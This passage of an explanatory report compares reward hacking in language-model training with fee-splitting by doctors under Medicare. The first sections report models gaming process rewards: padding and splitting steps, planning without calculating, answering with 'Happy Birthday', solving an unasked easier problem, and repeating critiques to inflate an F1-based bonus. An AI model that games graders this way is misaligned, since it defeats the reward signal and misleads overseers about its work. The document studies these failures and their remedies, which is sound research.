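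Much of the growth comes from splitting. The earlier solution converts 17 in base $b$ to $b + 7$ in one step. The later one takes three steps to turn to the number, write it as $1 \cdot b + 7$, and simplify that to $b + 7$. Some of the growth comes from padding. The later solution uses one step to note that the first number is written in base $b$ and another to note that the second number is too. The earlier solution also has some padding, since its sixth step repeats the fifth.

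The extra steps couldn't raise the model's score on this problem, because its share of correct steps was already 1 without them. The longer solution also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it two steps later, so a strict grader would mark 38 of its 39 steps correct.

The habit probably raises the reward on problems that the model gets wrong, because extra steps dilute the mistakes. A failed solution with two wrong steps gets about 0.358 if it has 19 steps and about 0.379 if it has 39. Rahman and colleagues used a training method, GRPO, that can magnify this small difference. It generates a group of solutions to each problem, here 16, and scores each one relative to the group's average and spread. If all 16 fail, they all get 0 for the final answer, so their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps. A gap of 0.02 can then influence the model as strongly as a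 gap of 1 would in another group. A model that learns to write shorter steps on hard problems may do the same on easy ones.

The evidence for splitting is one pair of solutions that readers can check line by line, plus curves showing that the average step count rose. Rahman and colleagues don't measure how much of the increase came from splitting and how much from padding, but they report that this reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four rewards they compared.

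Another of their rewards made the step count grow even more, although it depended only on how the reward model judged the final answer. To avoid discouraging good work, training ignored correct steps in failed solutions, and it also ignored wrong steps in successful ones. Training therefore penalized a failed solution only for the steps that the reward model marked as wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that their reward model missed many errors in long solutions, so the trained model could avoid most of the penalty for a failed solution by making it long.

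This happened in a version without a penalty for extra steps. The full method was the most accurate of the four, averaging 44.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. So information about individual steps helped, provided the designers kept the number of steps down.

For their main results, however, Rahman and colleagues based the reward only on the reward model's verdict, so the model in training received a single reward for each whole solution. The reward model still commented on every step before its verdict. Across six benchmarks, the trained model averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known correct answers.

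Agents can exploit even a single reward per response. Without strict formatting rules, the model learned to add a second, easier problem to its response and solve that one correctly. In one example, it had to work out how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, which nobody had asked for, and received full marks. Accuracy on real test problems fell almost to zero. The model had changed which problem the reward model was grading, but it still collected one reward for one response, so this isn't fragmentation. The remedy was to allow exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

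### Too few steps

A reward that depends on the number of steps can also reduce that number. Rahman and colleagues tested a reward in which each correct step of an $n$-step solution earned $1/n$ and each wrong step lost $1/n$. A fully correct solution earns 1 however many steps it has, so the reward by itself seems to favor neither splitting nor merging steps. But the training method also subtracted the average step reward from every step, which can penalize long solutions in the same way as the baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried.

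Here too, the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, so both cases show merging, the opposite of splitting.

Cheng and colleagues compared training on the sum of the step scores with training on their minimum, again using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the model averaged 39.5% across five math benchmarks. When they trained it on the sum, its performance collapsed after about 25 updates, and the average had fallen to around 30% by update 80. Training on the minimum remained stable for more than 200 updates and improved the model's performance from its starting point.

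Training on the sum of the step scores led to padding for Gao and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues describe a different failure, which they call "only thinking, not solving." In their example, the model has to rotate a complex number around a point. It plans the solution in the first three steps and gets the calculation wrong in the next six. The planning steps score well because they contain little that could be wrong, while some of the calculating steps score badly. Training on the sum therefore makes the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, until the model plans without calculating.

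This is related to padding, because the model collects rewards for steps that lead nowhere. But unlike a padded solution, which contains the work plus surplus steps, this one leaves out the work that is poorly rewarded. Similarly, a contractor paid for each drawing and each wall might deliver only drawings if he lost money on walls. Merging or capping the surplus steps wouldn't help, because the model would still skip the poorly rewarded ones.

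Using the minimum also failed in another way. After about 270 updates, the model began to answer math problems with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point. A polite phrase contains no mistake, so it scored well, and because the response had no other steps, its score was also the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. The model had stopped producing solution steps, which is an extreme result of the incentive to leave steps out, not a form of fragmentation.

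The remedy was to provide the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and reward the model for getting those right. The model then averaged 53.3% across the five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on correct answers. This overstates the improvement somewhat, because about 4.5 of the 5 points come from a single benchmark of 40 problems, where the score was 82.5% instead of 60%. The evidence that the correct answers kept training stable is stronger, because it doesn't depend on one small benchmark.

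Even this combination failed in a further experiment, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and trained a related model, Qwen2.5-7B. For 360 updates, all the highly repetitive responses had wrong answers, and they did no visible damage. Then a few extremely repetitive responses had the correct answer and earned the full reward for correctness. Training collapsed within five updates.

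Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by detecting repetitive responses and withholding their reward for a correct answer. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. They blame the rewarded repetitive responses for the collapse. If they are right, the model wasn't really padding its responses to earn more reward, since the reward was for the correct answer and the repeated text added nothing to it. Their smooth version of the minimum rises slightly when a model adds high-scoring steps, so the step scores may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

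### Flooding a grader with critiques

The steps in these cases are all parts of math solutions, but the same thing can happen with any output that a grader breaks into countable pieces. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models as critics that read two responses to the same request, comment on both, and pick the better one. Because there are only two options, a critic can easily pick the right response for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed comments, so they added a reward for comments that resemble a human reviewer's.

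At first they measured the resemblance by *recall*, the share of the human's points that the critic also makes. Suppose the human made three points. A critic that writes three comments and matches two of those points has a recall of 67%, while one that writes twenty comments and happens to cover all three has a recall of 100%. An extra comment can raise recall but never lower it, so the critic learned to write far too many, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward went up.

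Recall had looked like an excellent measure before training. Wang and colleagues compared several measures with their own judgments of 49 sample critiques, and a version of recall matched their judgments on 46, more than any other measure. But those critiques came from models that hadn't been rewarded for recall, and a good result on such examples doesn't show how a measure will hold up once a model is trained to maximize it.

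They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the critic's comments that match a human point. The critic with twenty comments now scores 0.26, and the one with three comments 0.67. They also turned the score into a fixed bonus, which the critic earned if its F1 score was above 0.5 and it had picked the right response.

With longer training, the critic got around this too, by writing the same comment over and over. F1 should penalize repetition, but only if the grader recognizes the duplicates. Suppose the human made two points and the critic writes four comments, one of which matches. Its F1 score is 0.33, so it gets no bonus. If it adds ten copies of the matching comment and the grader counts each one as a match, precision rises from 25% to 79% and the F1 score rises to 0.61, enough for the bonus. So padding can increase the reward even when the bonus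 has a fixed size, if it lifts the critic's score over the threshold.

Both episodes are examples of padding, but the evidence is anecdotal. Wang and colleagues describe them in an appendix of practical lessons, without saying how many comments the critic wrote or how much its performance dropped. In response to the copied comments, they instructed the grader to check first whether the critic was making the same argument more than once. They don't report how often the grader still missed an argument repeated in different words.

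## Do doctors split services when each one is paid separately?

In Medicare's records of prostate biopsies, urologists who collect a fee for each jar of tissue send more jars per biopsy than urologists who don't. The records cover thousands of doctors, far more than the handful of training runs in which models learned to pad or split their steps. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to a payment scheme, and there can be good medical reasons to send more jars.

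### Two fees for one biopsy

To look for prostate cancer, a urologist uses a needle to remove thin cylinders of tissue from the prostate, commonly twelve. These are called *cores*, and each is about half an inch long. The cores go into jars, and the urologist decides how many to put in each. A laboratory turns the contents of each jar into slides, which a pathologist examines under a microscope.

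*Linkages Between Utilization of Prostate Surgical Pathology Services and Physician Self-Referral* (Mitchell, 2012) reports that in 2010 Medicare paid a single fee of \$237 for a prostate biopsy, whether the urologist took six cores or twelve, and about \$104 for the pathology on each jar of cores. Pathology on twelve cores brought in \$624 if they were put in six jars and \$1,248 if they were put in twelve. This is again a flat fee per event, so splitting the cores into one more jar is profitable whenever that jar costs less than \$104 to prepare and examine.

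Only whoever bills for the pathology earns money from the jars, so a urologist who sends them to an outside laboratory earns nothing from them. US law generally bars doctors from *self-referral*, which means sending Medicare patients to a business in which the doctor has a financial stake. But it exempts some services that a practice provides itself, mainly so that patients could get a simple X-ray or blood test during an office visit. Urology practices used this exemption to open their own pathology laboratories, or to contract for the work and bill Medicare for it.

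This allows a comparison between two urologists in the same town who face the same price list, only one of whom earns more from twelve jars than from six.

Self-referral also gives a practice a reason to do more biopsies, since each one can now bring in \$1,485 instead of \$237. Extra biopsies add volume and may be unnecessary, but they don't divide one service into several, so they have to be counted separately from extra jars.

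### Jars in twenty counties

Mitchell used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2007 to compare 13 counties where at least one urology practice billed for its own pathology with 7 counties where none did. Claims don't show whether a doctor has a stake in the laboratory, so Mitchell matched each biopsy with the pathology bills from one week before it to two weeks after, and classified it as self-referred if the same provider number or tax number appeared on both. Mitchell did not classify a hospital biopsy as self-referred just because the urologist and the pathologist belonged to the same large practice plan.

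In 2007, Medicare received bills for 124 jars per 1,000 men in the counties with self-referral and 45 per 1,000 in the others. That gap overstates the splitting, because urologists in the self-referral counties also did about 67% more biopsies (13.5 per 1,000 men, compared with 8.1). Dividing jars by biopsies gives 9.2 jars per biopsy in the self-referral counties and 5.6 in the others, a difference of about 65%. The extra biopsies and the extra jars per biopsy therefore contributed almost equally to the gap.

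Mitchell also reports what share of the biopsies and jars came from self-referring urologists, so readers can compare doctors within the same counties.

| Approximate jars per biopsy | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Counties without self-referral | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Counties with self-referral, other urologists | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Counties with self-referral, self-referring urologists | 11.5 | 11.9 |

The self-referring urologists used nearly twelve jars, about one for each core in a standard biopsy, while their neighbors used about seven. Those neighbors earned nothing from the jars but still used more than urologists in the counties without self-referral, so the two groups of counties must differ in other ways too. The number of jars also rose in every row, as one would expect if medical habits were changing.

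A regression that compares each county with itself over time controls for lasting differences between counties. When the self-referred share rose by 10 percentage points, there were 8.3 more jars per 1,000 men but no significant change in the number of biopsies. This suggests that doctors were dividing each biopsy into more jars more than they were doing extra biopsies, although the data cover only 20 counties and three years.

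One detail of Mitchell's method may exaggerate the effect. Mitchell first classified a county in Georgia as having no self-referral, then noticed its surprisingly high jar count and discovered that a local practice owned a laboratory in South Carolina. The correction was right, but looking harder for hidden laboratories where counts are high strengthens the measured link between self-referral and high counts. Trade groups for laboratories and pathologists, whose members lose business when urologists bring pathology in-house, funded the study.

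Mitchell also describes a government audit of a Florida urology practice that began billing for its own pathology in September 2004. The practice had sent an average of one jar per biopsy before that, and it averaged nine in the next four months. Other pathology providers in Florida billed for 5.5 jars per biopsy.

The Florida practice is close to a pure case of splitting. A standard prostate biopsy at the time involved at least six cores, so the practice had almost certainly been putting several cores in its one jar. In most of the data, a higher jar count could instead mean that the urologist took more tissue, since Medicare pays for a biopsy regardless of how many cores it yielded. Some of the practice's change may still have been an improvement, because other practices used far more than one jar per biopsy.

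### Urologists who began to self-refer

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, did a much larger study, *Medicare* (2013). It used all Medicare claims for doctors' services and examined dermatologists and gastroenterologists as well as urologists. For men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, the blood marker that most often leads to a prostate biopsy, self-referring urologists billed for an average of 12.5 jars per biopsy, compared with 8.5 for other urologists.

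The gap was much smaller where there was less to divide. For bladder cancer, self-referring urologists averaged 1.8 jars per biopsy and the others 1.7. Self-referring and other dermatologists also differed by only about 0.2 jars for the most common skin diagnoses. A prostate biopsy produces a dozen similar pieces of tissue, and the doctor has wide discretion over how to group them, so an incentive to split should have the most effect there.

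GAO also followed doctors who began to self-refer in 2009. The table shows the average number of jars per urologist, counting all kinds of biopsy.

| Urologists | 2008 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began to self-refer in 2009 | 257 | 408 | +58.5% |
| Self-referred throughout | 289 | 323 | +11.6% |
| Never self-referred | 176 | 175 | −0.2% |

This is better evidence than a comparison between counties, because it compares each doctor with his or her own earlier record. Professional associations objected that some of these doctors might have joined larger practices with more patients or different habits. GAO had checked this by looking only at doctors who stayed in the same practice. These doctors' jar counts rose by between 6.8% and 38.6%, depending on the specialty. That was a smaller increase than for all doctors who switched, but a larger one than for doctors whose status didn't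 change. So changing practices probably explains part of the increase.

Among the doctors who switched, GAO traced the increase to more jars per biopsy. It also found that self-referring urologists did about as many biopsies as other urologists with a similar number of Medicare patients. So the national data for urology show splitting, or at least more jars, without many more biopsies. In dermatology, however, self-referring doctors with more than 500 Medicare patients did 38% more biopsies than their peers.

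The study's most widely quoted figures combine the two effects. GAO estimated that self-referring doctors ordered 918,000 more jars in 2010 than they would have if they had matched other doctors of the same specialty and practice size in both biopsies and jars per biopsy. The extra jars cost Medicare about \$69 million. These totals cover all three specialties, and dermatologists accounted for 59% of self-referred jars, while urologists accounted for 16%. The estimate also doesn't distinguish useful jars from useless ones. GAO wrote only that Medicare could save money to the extent that the extra jars were unnecessary.

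### The urologists' reply

David Penson, health policy chair of the American Urological Association, and Deepak Kapoor, president of an association of large urology practices, rejected the report in a joint statement. According to Urology Times, they called the idea that urologists use such services for financial gain "both fundamentally wrong and offensive." The College of American Pathologists welcomed the report and wanted Congress to go further and end the exception for in-office pathology.

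The urologists argue on medical grounds that the standard biopsy grew from six cores to between ten and twelve because studies suggested that taking more tissue finds more cancers. They also argue that separate jars make the tissue easier to handle and show exactly where a tumor is, which matters for treatments that target only part of the prostate.

With twelve cores in six jars, the laboratory can still report which of six regions contained cancer. It is disputed whether six more jars, worth another \$624, add anything useful. Penson (2013), in *A Modest Proposal*, cites an expert panel of his own association that recommended no more than two cores per jar. The panel found no conclusive evidence that one core per jar leads to better diagnoses than two. Its findings support using six jars for a standard biopsy and leave the benefit of twelve unproven.

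Two smaller studies also give little support to the extra jars. *Urologist's Impact on Needle Core Prostate Biopsy Histopathologic Variables* analyzed 1,001 biopsies at one institution and found that the number of jars varied by urologist but didn't correlate with finding cancer. One urologist had changed his routine, and his detection rate didn't differ significantly between 6–9 jars and 12–14. In Finland, *Length of prostate biopsies is not necessarily compromised by pooling multiple cores* compared twelve separate jars with two pooled jars, one for each side of the prostate, and concluded that pooling doesn't necessarily leave the pathologist with shorter pieces of tissue. But with two jars, the pathologist can tell only which side a tumor is on, and neither study tests whether a more precise location improves treatment.

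Kapoor, Bostwick and colleagues give the most detailed defense in *Utilization Trends and Positive Biopsy Rates for Prostate Biopsies*. They gathered laboratory records of 437,937 biopsies from 2005 to 2011, some from 29 urology practices with their own laboratories and the rest from a large outside laboratory.

| Jars per biopsy | 2005–2008 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Practices with their own laboratory | 9.8 | 10.6 |
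| Outside laboratory | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that urologists everywhere were moving toward ten to twelve jars, and that large practices reached that number first because they can change the routine for all their doctors at once. The practices with their own laboratories averaged about 32 urologists each, while the outside laboratory's customers averaged fewer than two.

This is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap. It fits the rising counts in Mitchell's data, but it fits GAO's figures less well. In 2010 GAO still found a difference of four jars for men with raised antigen levels, whereas Kapoor and colleagues put the overall difference for 2009 to 2011 at 0.6. GAO's figure deserves more weight as a description of Medicare because it comes from all claims, while Kapoor's comes from practices that chose to submit data and from a single laboratory. Bostwick, the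 second author, is from that laboratory.

The outside laboratory is also an imperfect control because it too was paid for every jar, even though the urologists who filled the jars weren't. Penson predicts that if Congress banned in-house laboratories, pathologists would probably ask urologists for as many jars as possible. If outside laboratories were already asking for extra jars, comparing the two groups would understate the effect of paying by the jar.

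Kapoor and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the number of jars and the share of biopsies that found cancer. A correlation that high must come from averages, because individual patients' results vary far too much. They also had no record of how many cores each jar contained, so the extra cancers could have come from taking more tissue rather than from using more jars. Over the whole period, practices with their own laboratories used 10.2 jars per biopsy and the outside laboratory's customers used 9.0, but both found cancer in 40.3% of biopsies, which suggests that using more jars did not in itself find more cancer.

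The identical cancer rate in Kapoor and colleagues' records is some evidence against the separate charge that self-referring urologists do needless biopsies, because biopsying many healthy men should lower the rate. But a second study by Mitchell had reported that urologists with a financial interest did more biopsies and found cancer less often. Plandowski and Iczkowski (2012) responded in *CAP Today*, in *Self-referral for pathology of biopsy specimens*, by raising the question of the standard of care. The president of the College of American Pathologists answered that the study had examined billing practices and wasn't designed to settle that question. The evidence for extra jars is therefore more consistent than the evidence for extra biopsies.

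### A lower price per jar

GAO recommended that Medicare change its payment method so that doctors would gain less from sending more jars. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicare, replied that it had already done so. In 2013 it had cut the payment per jar by about 30%, after concluding that preparing the slides took fewer resources than the old price was based on.

The cut lowered the price per jar from roughly \$104 to \$73. Suppose each extra jar costs a practice's laboratory \$40 in materials and staff time. Before the cut, the practice made an extra \$384 after costs by using twelve jars instead of six. Afterward, it still made about \$200 extra.

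The department reasoned that the more the price of a service exceeds its cost, the more reason doctors have to provide extra services. This is correct, but the relevant cost is that of processing one more jar, which is hard for Medicare to determine. A laboratory has to buy equipment and hire staff before it can process its first jar, so the average cost per jar is higher than the cost of adding one. Paying the average cost therefore makes an extra jar profitable, but paying only the cost of adding a jar may not be enough to keep the laboratory open.

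GAO calculated that the same 918,000 extra jars would have cost Medicare \$48 million at the new price instead of \$69 million. GAO continued to ask for a different payment method.

### One fee for any number of jars

Medicare had already tried such a method on a small scale. Some high-risk men have a *saturation biopsy*, which typically takes 30 to 60 cores. According to GAO, Medicare would have paid about \$3,116 for 30 jars at the ordinary 2009 price, but it introduced a single payment of about \$1,233 for any number of jars from 21 to 40.

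Medicare then extended the idea in steps. From 2012, one of its automatic billing rules limited separate payment to four jars per prostate biopsy, according to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Reduces Payment for Misvalued Pathology Codes*. Medicare later raised the limit to nine jars, with flat payments for ten or more. Fiegl (2014) reported that it adopted one code for all prostate biopsies from 2015, over the objections of the College of American Pathologists. According to G2 Intelligence, the aim was to simplify billing and reduce the incentive for overuse.

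This was much like what Penson had proposed in 2013. He pointed out that surgeons don't earn more for removing twenty lymph nodes than for removing ten, and saw no reason to pay pathologists by the piece either.

Medicare also cut the new fee, by 18% for 2016 according to O'Reilly (2015). AAPC, an organization for medical coders, later gave the payment as \$354, about what Medicare would have paid for five jars at the ordinary price. Because the fee is fixed, each extra jar adds cost but no revenue. A practice now earns most by putting all twelve cores in one jar, but this would lose the information about where the tumor is. The fixed fee thus removed the incentive to split samples but created one to merge them, and Medicare relies on medical standards to keep doctors from merging too much.

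There seems to be no published comparison of how many jars urologists used before and after 2015. One obstacle is that the new code covers any number of jars, so a Medicare bill no longer shows how many there were. Researchers would need laboratory records, like those Kapoor and colleagues collected. The bills also don't show who is self-referring. GAO had asked for a mark on each claim to identify self-referred pathology, but noted that by March 2024 Medicare had reported no further action.

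Comparing Medicare patients with privately insured ones might show whether the fee affects how many jars urologists use. The AUA, the urologists' association, tells its members to bill Medicare once per biopsy but notes that private insurers ask for the older code, which pays per jar. If the same urologists now use fewer jars for Medicare patients than for privately insured men of a similar age, the fee is a likely reason. If they use twelve for both, they could think separate jars are worthwhile, or their practice could have one routine for everyone and still earn enough from private patients to keep that routine.

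## Do billing rules that reject duplicate claims stop the splitting?

Medicare now pays one fee for the pathology of a prostate biopsy, but it still pays for most services code by code. It screens bills with *claim edits*, automatic rules that reject or reduce a bill when its codes overlap or its counts are implausible. The main edits stop a doctor from being paid for a whole procedure and again for its parts, but only if both bills show the same provider, patient and date of service. They are weaker when the doctor declares that the two services were distinct.

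### One claim, step by step

CMS launched its main set of edits, the National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI), in 1996. It now includes over 4.5 million edits, according to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026). They cover pairs of codes that don't belong on the same bill, implausibly many units, and add-on codes without a suitable main code.

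Suppose a family doctor gives a patient a full electrocardiogram (ECG) and trims three toenails. The office sends Medicare a claim with three lines. The first is for the ECG. The second is for a rhythm strip, a recording of the heartbeat that is already part of the full ECG. The third is for trimming 13 toenails, because someone typed 13 instead of 3. (MedPAC uses the rhythm strip and the 13 toenails as examples of what the edits catch.)

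The claim goes to one of the private contractors that process Medicare's bills. The contractor's software first checks that the claim is complete, then looks for exact duplicates of earlier claims. This claim passes both checks, so the software then applies the NCCI edits.

The ECG and the rhythm strip are on Medicare's list of code pairs, so Medicare pays for the ECG and denies the strip. Billing them separately doesn't help, because the software also searches earlier claims. If Medicare has already paid for the strip when the ECG bill arrives, it usually subtracts that amount from the ECG payment (CMS, *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024*, 2025).

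The 13 toenails exceed a unit limit, which CMS calls a "medically unlikely edit." If the limit is ten, Medicare denies all 13 units, not just the three above the limit. The office can then correct the number and resubmit the claim. According to CMS's *Medicare NCCI FAQ Library*, some limits apply to each line of a claim and others to the total for the day. Under a daily limit, Medicare also denies the claim if the provider bills seven toenails on one line and six on the next.

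This claim has no add-on codes, which pay for extra work on top of a main procedure. Medicare pays for an add-on only if the provider also bills a matching main code. In MedPAC's example, a surgeon bills for removing a disc from the lower spine and for an add-on meant for operations on a vertebra, and the edit rejects the claim.

None of these rules would catch an unnecessary ECG, since the NCCI edits don't use the diagnosis. Medicare does require advance approval for a short list of services that doctors and suppliers often overuse, including some braces and spinal procedures.

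### When the doctor declares two services distinct

Two codes that normally overlap can sometimes describe separate work. The fee for an infusion includes placing the catheter, so a provider can't normally bill for both. But if the provider places another catheter at a different site later that day, the second placement isn't part of the infusion. The provider can then attach a *modifier*, a two-digit code, to the catheter line, and Medicare pays for both services. CMS decides for each code pair whether a modifier can override the edit.

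Modifier 59 is a general declaration that a service was distinct, for example because it involved a different session, incision or injury. The provider who attaches it also gets paid for the service, and the software can't check the declaration against the medical record.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Use of Modifier 59 to Bypass Medicare's National Correct Coding Initiative Edits* (2005) tested how often these declarations were justified. In fiscal year 2003, Medicare approved \$370 million for services that got past the code-pair edits with a modifier, and modifier 59 accounted for \$245 million of that. After excluding some groups, such as pairs in which the second service cost \$24 or less, the auditors randomly sampled 350 code pairs from about 3.4 million with this modifier. They were able to analyze 341. Professional coders used the medical records to judge whether both services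 had taken place and whether they were distinct.

| Problem | Share of code pairs | Estimated improper payments |
|---|---|---|
| Services were not distinct | 15% | \$31 million |
| Services were not adequately documented | 25% | \$28 million |
| Total | 40% | \$59 million |

The 15% is the better estimate of how often providers used the modifier to be paid twice for overlapping work. The most common case involved bone marrow. A doctor can draw out liquid marrow with a needle and also remove a small solid sample, but the rules treat these as distinct services only if the doctor uses separate incisions or sessions. This pair accounted for 13 of the 62 cases in the sample where services weren't distinct, and in all 13 the doctor had taken both samples through the same incision. The doctors did take the second sample, but they charged separately for work that the first fee was supposed to cover.

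In the other 25%, some providers may have done distinct work without recording it properly, and others used the wrong code. In one case, the provider billed for two podiatry services, but the record showed only that the patient had come to pick up medication.

The audit also shows why Medicare allows exceptions. About 60% of the code pairs met the requirements, and a rule that allowed no modifiers would have denied payment for the second service in each of those pairs.

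Only 11 of Medicare's 56 regional contractors reviewed how providers used modifier 59 between 2002 and 2004. A third of their 32 reviews found error rates of at least 40%, and three reviews of the bone marrow pair found rates of nearly 100%. Five reviews found no errors. Many of these contractors had looked at the modifier because something in their data already seemed wrong, so their results don't show how common misuse was elsewhere.

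These figures are more than twenty years old. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Nationwide Generally Did Not Comply With Medicare Requirements* later found widespread errors in hospitals' bills for a heart biopsy together with a right heart catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the right side of the heart. That audit covered only this combination, so it can't show whether the overall error rate has changed.

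### What the rules save

The latest official figures for each type of edit are for fiscal year 2024.

| Type of edit | Estimated Medicare savings |
|---|---|
| Unit limits | \$489.9 million |
| Code pairs | \$151.1 million |
| Add-on codes | \$15.5 million |

Together these come to about \$657 million, or 2.5% of the \$26.3 billion that CMS says it saved Medicare that year by preventing and recovering improper payments. Revoking providers' permission to bill Medicare saved an estimated \$12.2 billion. CMS (2026) reports that total savings rose to \$41.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 but doesn't break them down by type of edit.

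Adding up every denied claim would exaggerate the savings, because providers often resubmit. Suppose Medicare pays \$5 per toenail, and an office bills for 13 toenails instead of three and submits the claim three times before noticing the mistake. The denied claims add up to \$195. But Medicare would have paid at most \$65, and it still pays \$15 once the office corrects the claim, so it saves at most \$50.

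CMS therefore counts only the first denial of each service. It estimates what Medicare would have paid, leaving out the patient's share, and subtracts any later payment for the same code, provider, patient and date. For the toenails, that gives \$50 before removing the patient's share. CMS's *NCCI MUE and PTP Edit Savings Guidance for State Medicaid Agencies* (2019) recommends the same approach to the states, which run Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. For unit limits, the guidance adds that a state should count no savings if it later pays for at least as many units as the limit allows.

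This method misses some rebilling. Suppose Medicare denies the rhythm strip and the office bills for the same work again under a different code. If Medicare pays, the whole denial still counts as savings because the calculation doesn't link the payment to the denial. The same happens if another provider submits the second bill. CMS also collects the data 90 days after the fiscal year ends, but providers have up to a year to submit a claim and more time to appeal. CMS expects these later claims and appeals to affect only a small share of denials.

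The figures also leave out deterrence. CMS publishes its code pairs and most of its unit limits, so a billing office can check a claim before sending it. If every office removed the overlapping codes first, the measured savings would be zero even though the edits were working perfectly. CMS acknowledges that deterrence is hard to measure. The \$151 million for code pairs could be low because providers have stopped billing for overlapping services or because they attach modifiers and get paid, and the savings figures don't show which.

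The larger figure for unit limits also doesn't show how much splitting they prevented, because CMS designed these limits partly to catch clerical errors. The \$50 saved on toenails, for instance, came from a typing mistake.

### Wrongful denials

CMS sets each unit limit high enough to allow the vast majority of correct claims, so a few correct claims will exceed it. For example, one unit of the steroid dexamethasone is one milligram. A doctor with good reason to inject an unusually large dose could exceed the limit, and Medicare would then deny payment for the whole dose.

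A doctor who needs to bill more units than a limit allows can put the extra units on a separate line with a modifier, if the limit applies to each line of the claim. Otherwise the doctor can appeal and send the medical records. CMS keeps some limits confidential, which makes it harder for providers to bill right up to them, but a provider may discover such a limit only when a claim is denied.

In 2024, Medicare's contractors initially denied 8% of claims from hospitals and similar institutions, 10% for doctors' and outpatient services, and 14% for medical equipment and supplies, according to MedPAC. These rates cover denials for every reason, so they don't show how often the NCCI edits reject a correct claim.

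Providers have five levels of appeal, but appealing takes time. If Medicare wrongly denies a \$20 service and an appeal would cost the practice \$40 in staff time, the practice probably won't appeal. CMS's method would then count the denial as savings, as if the claim had been improper. A stricter limit could therefore appear to save more money because it rejected more correct claims that weren't worth an appeal.

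### Follow-up visits and second procedures

The *accounting window* is the period within which Medicare compares services. It is one day for code pairs and unit limits, but longer for some operations. Surgeons receive a "global" fee that covers the operation and certain related visits.

Noridian's *Minor Surgery and Endoscopies*, a guide from one of Medicare's contractors, gives the example of a doctor who stitches a scalp wound. If the doctor only decides that the wound needs stitches and asks about allergies and vaccinations, the fee for stitching covers the visit. If the patient has a head injury and the doctor also does a full neurological examination, the doctor can bill for the visit as well.

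The fee for some minor operations also covers the doctor's follow-up for ten days. Splitting that follow-up into three short visits earns the doctor nothing extra, though a visit on the eleventh day would earn another fee. The doctor is also paid the same for skipping the follow-up, so the arrangement removes the reward for useful visits as well as unnecessary ones.

When a doctor does two procedures on the same day, Medicare often pays for both but reduces the second fee. Suppose a gastroenterologist examines a patient's colon, removes a growth and takes a biopsy somewhere else. In Noridian's example, the fee for a colonoscopy with removal of a growth is \$374.56, and the fee for one with a biopsy is \$285.98. Each includes \$255.40 for the basic examination, which the doctor does only once. Medicare therefore pays the first fee in full and adds the remaining \$30.58 of the second, for a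 total of \$405.14.

If the doctor did the two procedures on separate days, the full fees would add up to \$660.54. That is \$255.40 more than for doing both on the same day, which is exactly the price of a second examination. The doctor would actually have to do that examination, so splitting would be profitable only if the extra session cost less than \$255.40. The same calculation applies to the physical therapist who earns a fixed amount for every session.

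Medicare uses a simpler discount for endoscopies of different parts of the body. It pays the full fee for the more expensive one and half the fee for the other. If a colonoscopy pays \$300 and an examination of the stomach pays \$200, the doctor earns \$400 for doing both on the same day and \$500 for doing them on separate days.

The discount makes sense because preparing a patient once takes less work than doing it twice. But it also gives the doctor a reason to schedule a second session whenever that session would cost the doctor less than the discount.

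### One day or two?

How often doctors schedule a second session depends heavily on where they work. Wang, Hutfless and colleagues (2019), in *Same-Day vs Different-Day Elective Upper and Lower Endoscopic Procedures by Setting*, studied 4,028,587 pairs of endoscopies in Medicare patients between 2011 and mid-2018. Each pair was an upper endoscopy, through the mouth, and a lower endoscopy, through the anus, within 90 days of each other. The rates in the table come from a summary by the researchers' institution, Johns Hopkins Medicine, titled *When Possible, Upper and Lower GI Endoscopies Should Be Done on Same* (2019).

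| Setting | Share of all pairs | Pairs done on different days |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital outpatient departments | 52.5% | 13.6% |
| Surgery centers | 43.3% | 22.2% |
| Doctors' offices | 4.2% | 47.7% |

Overall, doctors did about 19% of the pairs on different days. The rate in offices stands out, but few of the procedures are done there.

Differences in patients and doctors across settings explain much of the gap. The odds of different-day procedures (the number of different-day pairs divided by the number of same-day pairs) were nearly six times as high in offices as in hospitals. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and location, the odds were twice as high. For surgery centers, the odds relative to hospitals fell from about 1.8 times as high to 1.3.

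The researchers also looked at nearly 1,000 doctors who worked both in an office and in a hospital. These doctors did 37.3% of their office pairs on different days, compared with 15.4% of their hospital pairs. So differences in doctors' training or habits don't fully explain the gap. But the doctors may have treated different kinds of patients in the two places. For example, they might have taken frail patients to the hospital and done both procedures at once to avoid a second sedation.

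The half-price rule can't explain the gap by itself, because it applies in all three settings. Facility fees are a more likely financial reason. A second session brings in a second facility fee, and a doctor who owns part of a surgery center gets a share of it, while in a hospital the fee normally goes to the hospital. The researchers suggest that such incentives may contribute, but they didn't observe a change in payment, so they can't show how many procedures doctors split for money.

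Martin Makary, the study's senior author, acknowledged in Healio's *Different-day endoscopic procedures more common in physician offices* (2019) that some patients need two sessions. A doctor might look for the cause of anemia with a colonoscopy, find nothing, and only then decide to examine the stomach. A clinic may also have no slot long enough for both procedures.

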